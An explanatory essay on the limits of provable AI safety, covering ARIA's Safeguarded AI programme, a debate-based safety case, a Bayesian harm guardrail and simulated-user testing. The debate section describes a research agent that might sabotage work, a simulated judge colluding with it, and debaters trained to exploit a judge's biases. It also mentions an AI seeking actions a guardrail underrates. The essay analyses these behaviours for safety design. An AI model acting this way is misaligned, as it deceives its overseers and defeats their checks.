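Suppose a verifier shows that a car fails in at most 3% of encounters in the model, and error in the human model could add up to 5 percentage points. The real failure rate is then at most 8%. A better verifier might lower the first figure to 0.1%, and the bound to 5.1%. Even unlimited computing power could not lower the bound below 5%, because the remaining 5 points depend on how accurately the engineer has modeled pedestrians.

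AI can also reduce some errors in the human model by suggesting actions that the designer forgot, such as stepping backwards, and by labeling old recordings cheaply. But if a rare action isn't in the recordings, someone still has to watch people until it happens, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't shorten that wait.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme of that name, Ammann expects the same shift. She writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people write and audit those assumptions, for example by looking for hidden ones and for cases where a specification gives an unwanted result.

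### The Safeguarded AI programme in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first leader. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

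The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the work. General-purpose models were improving faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

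The second change was a narrower range of applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and has dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, though the first-round projects will be completed. ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann has become programme director and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further call with a deadline of 31 October 2026 offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified, security-critical software.

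Work on the wider theory continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Abate's project on certifying AI agents in the world as active, and the theory teams still aim for sound overapproximations of many kinds of system.

ARIA attributes the programme's move to cybersecurity to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of the threat. Proofs in cybersecurity also depend less on human models. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that decides which network traffic to let through. A proof about a firewall can cover every possible message, so it needs no model of the people who send them. People still affect security, since an administrator may choose the wrong settings or an employee may give away a password.

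The programme could therefore succeed in cybersecurity without showing that guarantees work where human behaviour is the main uncertainty. Ammann's list of possible later applications includes such cases, for example robots in human environments and healthcare delivery.

### Debate with a human judge

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their dispute to a small sub-question. A person decides that sub-question, and the winner receives a reward. Proponents hope that honest answers will win because an opponent can point out the flaws in dishonest ones.

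*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theorem that supports this hope under ideal conditions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, play optimally and can cross-examine each other, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in NEXP. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NEXP is a vast class of problems, including many whose solutions would take exponentially long even to check. The theorem treats the judge as an algorithm that carries out its short check correctly. As a model of a human, this describes someone who cannot do much work but cannot be fooled on a small question.

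Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, considered what a developer would need in practice. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their scenario, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The developer must defend four claims:

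- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- That share stays small during use, because training continues.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The human model supports the second claim. In the sketch, another AI model simulates the human judge, so the developer needs to bound both how far people's judgements differ systematically from the truth and how far the simulation differs systematically from people. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

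The two kinds of error affect training differently. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 20% of debates, the honest debater still wins 80% of the time, and training favours honesty. But if one type of misleading argument fools the judge 60% of the time, a debater that uses it wins more often than it loses, so training makes the debater use it more.

Trial debates could easily miss this weakness. If the misleading argument appears in 1% of them and the judge is right in 95% of the others, the judge's overall accuracy is 94.5%, only half a percentage point lower than it would be without the weakness. Yet the trained debater may exploit the weakness in every debate. Bakshi and Bose's robot arm failed in much the same way.

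Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring the judges' errors in trial debates, especially in subjects such as mathematics where the right answer is known. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects, that judges may have unnoticed biases, and that nobody knows how small the systematic error must be. Their main worry about the simulated judge is that it might misrepresent people on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind.

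Repeating the debate doesn't remove a bias that affects every debate. The sketch accepts the agent's final paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If each debate independently misses a flawed paper 10% of the time, only one flawed paper in 100,000 passes five debates. But if 1% of flawed papers exploit a shared bias, at least one in 100 passes.

The sketch also reduces its dependence on the judge by leaving out questions that involve value judgements and keeping to a field in which the researchers expect people to have fewer biases. It then assumes that the remaining errors are coordinated and as harmful as possible. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and 50 bad ones could cause an unacceptable outcome, the error rate has to stay below 0.5%. This worst-case reasoning is sensible because the developer can limit the damage without knowing which mistakes the judge will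 make, but the claim that the error rate stays below 0.5% still depends on the human model.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of many theories of how the world works, then bases its estimate on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The paper compares this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The highest estimate of harm from any member is always at least as high as the right member's, whereas a majority vote could be wrong.

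The guardrail can't let every theory block an action, so it ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let P* be the guardrail's initial probability for the true theory. If α is less than δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory. The true probability of harm is then never higher than the highest estimate among the theories it keeps.

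The proof relies on a property of Bayes' rule: data generated by the true theory rarely make that theory look very unlikely. The reciprocal of the theory's probability does not rise on average. By a standard inequality, there is therefore at most a δ chance that the probability ever falls to δ times its starting value.

Suppose the guardrail uses two theories about the pedestrian at the kerb. The first, with a starting probability of 90%, is that she never steps out. The second, with a starting probability of 10%, is that she is distracted and steps out with probability 0.02 per time step. With δ at 5%, α must be just under 0.005. While both theories are on the list, the guardrail uses a risk of 2% per step. It drops the second theory only after she has waited for 154 steps, about 15 seconds. A distracted pedestrian waits that long 4.5% of the time, just within the allowed 5%.

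This is better than the earlier section's confidence interval, which covered the average pedestrian but not the distracted one. The 10% doesn't have to match the true share of distracted pedestrians. The engineer only has to give the theory a probability above zero and choose α accordingly.

But the engineer does have to include the true theory. Suppose that in each theory, every pedestrian steps out at the same rate, and only that rate differs between theories. A guardrail that learns from randomly sampled moments will settle on the average rate and understate a distracted pedestrian's risk, just as the confidence interval did. When the true theory is missing, the probabilities concentrate on the theories closest to it, as Bengio and colleagues note, but even those theories can be wrong about harm.

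Adding more theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious. In a simulated game used to test the method, the player chose among ten actions, and a reward that was too high caused an "explosion". The test used 1,024 theories with equal starting probabilities, so a 95% guarantee required α below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to one, because the guardrail rarely intervened.

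The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the test did not show what happens when it is missing. A human model with 100 yes-or-no features would have about 10³⁰ theories. With equal starting probabilities, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and a single pessimistic theory that the data had not strongly contradicted could block an action.

People may also supply the records of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. While the records are correct, the data fit both theories equally well. If people overlook some harm, the data start to favour the second theory, and the guarantee no longer protects against the harm they overlook. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a reliable source of harm data to later work. They also list several open problems, including how to compute the probabilities efficiently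 and how to stop an AI system from finding actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

### Tests with simulated users

Ordinary testing can also use a simulated human, like the judge in the debate sketch. For example, a developer can have a language model play the customer in thousands of overnight conversations with an AI assistant. As with simulated pedestrians, the results bound the failure rate only for users who behave like the simulated customer.

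The Hε bound does little to close this gap. Suppose real users make a typing mistake in 60% of their messages and simulated users never do. The total variation distance is then at least 0.6 for a single message, and at least about 0.99 for a conversation of five messages if the mistakes are independent. The bound then allows almost any difference in the failure rate, even if typing mistakes have no effect on the assistant. Establishing a smaller bound requires evidence about which differences between real and simulated users affect the failure rate.

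A more direct method is to run a smaller test with real people. Suppose the assistant fails in 100 of 100,000 simulated conversations, or 0.1%, and in 6 of 600 real ones, or 1%. The real failure rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.2%, so the simulation underestimates it, and the simulation's larger sample doesn't narrow that range.

Multiplying future simulated rates by ten may not correct them, because the ratio can change as soon as someone improves the assistant. Suppose the simulated users trigger only a tenth of the failures that real users do. Once the developer has fixed those, the simulated failure rate is zero, but the real one has only fallen from 1% to 0.9%. Each round of testing and repair removes failures that the simulation can find, so the simulated result gradually becomes less informative about the failures that remain.

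Simulated users are much more useful for finding faults than for proving that an assistant is safe. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in reply to a certain series of messages, the fault is real even though a simulation wrote them. The developer only needs to judge whether a person could plausibly write something similar. Simulated users can also help to compare two versions of an assistant, provided the simulation's errors affect both about equally. That is doubtful if the developer trained one version on the same simulated users.

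### How to word the claim

A claim about safety around people should state which people it covers and under what conditions. It should give a limit on the error in the human model and explain where the limit came from. It should also state what the operator monitors and when the claim lapses. "Our taxi is provably safe around pedestrians" does none of this. With invented data, and the car from the first section, a company could write instead:

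> On dry streets in the Harbour district, a taxi running software version 4.2 at up to 17 mph will not touch a pedestrian while the taxi is moving, if it detects her at least 3 metres from its path and she moves at no more than 2 metres per second. We proved this for a model in which the taxi reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Between March and May 2026, we recorded 20,000 different pedestrians around taxis running this version, and 12 of them moved faster than 2 metres per second. We are 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in these conditions do so. The taxi brakes early for anyone moving faster than this, but may not stop in time. This claim expires on 31 December 2026, or earlier if we change the driving software or if more than 20 pedestrians in any batch of 10,000 exceed 2 metres per second.

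The recordings are of different pedestrians because recording the same commuters repeatedly would exaggerate the sample size. They also come from streets where version 4.2 was already driving, since people may react differently to another version. The figure of one in 1,000 is the rate at which pedestrians break the assumption, averaged over the district, and it could be much higher among children leaving a school. Most pedestrians who break the assumption would not be hit, but the company has no proof for those encounters, so it gives no collision rate.

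Naming the software version lets people check that the proof applies to the taxi in question. Ammann makes the related point that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system they are dealing with.

The conditions for lapsing are needed because a guarantee can become false even when its proof hasn't changed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment on similar grounds. It argues that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a finished system at deployment, and have given too little attention to their role in established safety engineering, where they help to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

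The company's threshold of 20 is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting changes quickly. If one pedestrian in 1,000 exceeds the limit, only about one batch of 10,000 in every 600 will contain more than 20 of them, so false alarms will be rare. But if the taxis meet 1,000 pedestrians a day, a batch takes ten days to fill. A sudden change in behaviour, such as at the start of a festival, could make the claim false for several days before it lapses. The company could use smaller batches and accept more false alarms, or suspend the claim during events it knows about.

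The same wording could apply to the research agent in the debate sketch. The population would be a type of research question and the people who judge the debates, and the conditions would include the isolated data centre and its regular resets. The claim would lapse when the developer replaced the agent or the simulated judge, or when the agent moved to a new kind of question. The developer would also have to give a limit on the judges' systematic error. At present, the developer could estimate that limit only from questions with known answers, so the claim would have to state the assumption that people judge other questions equally well.
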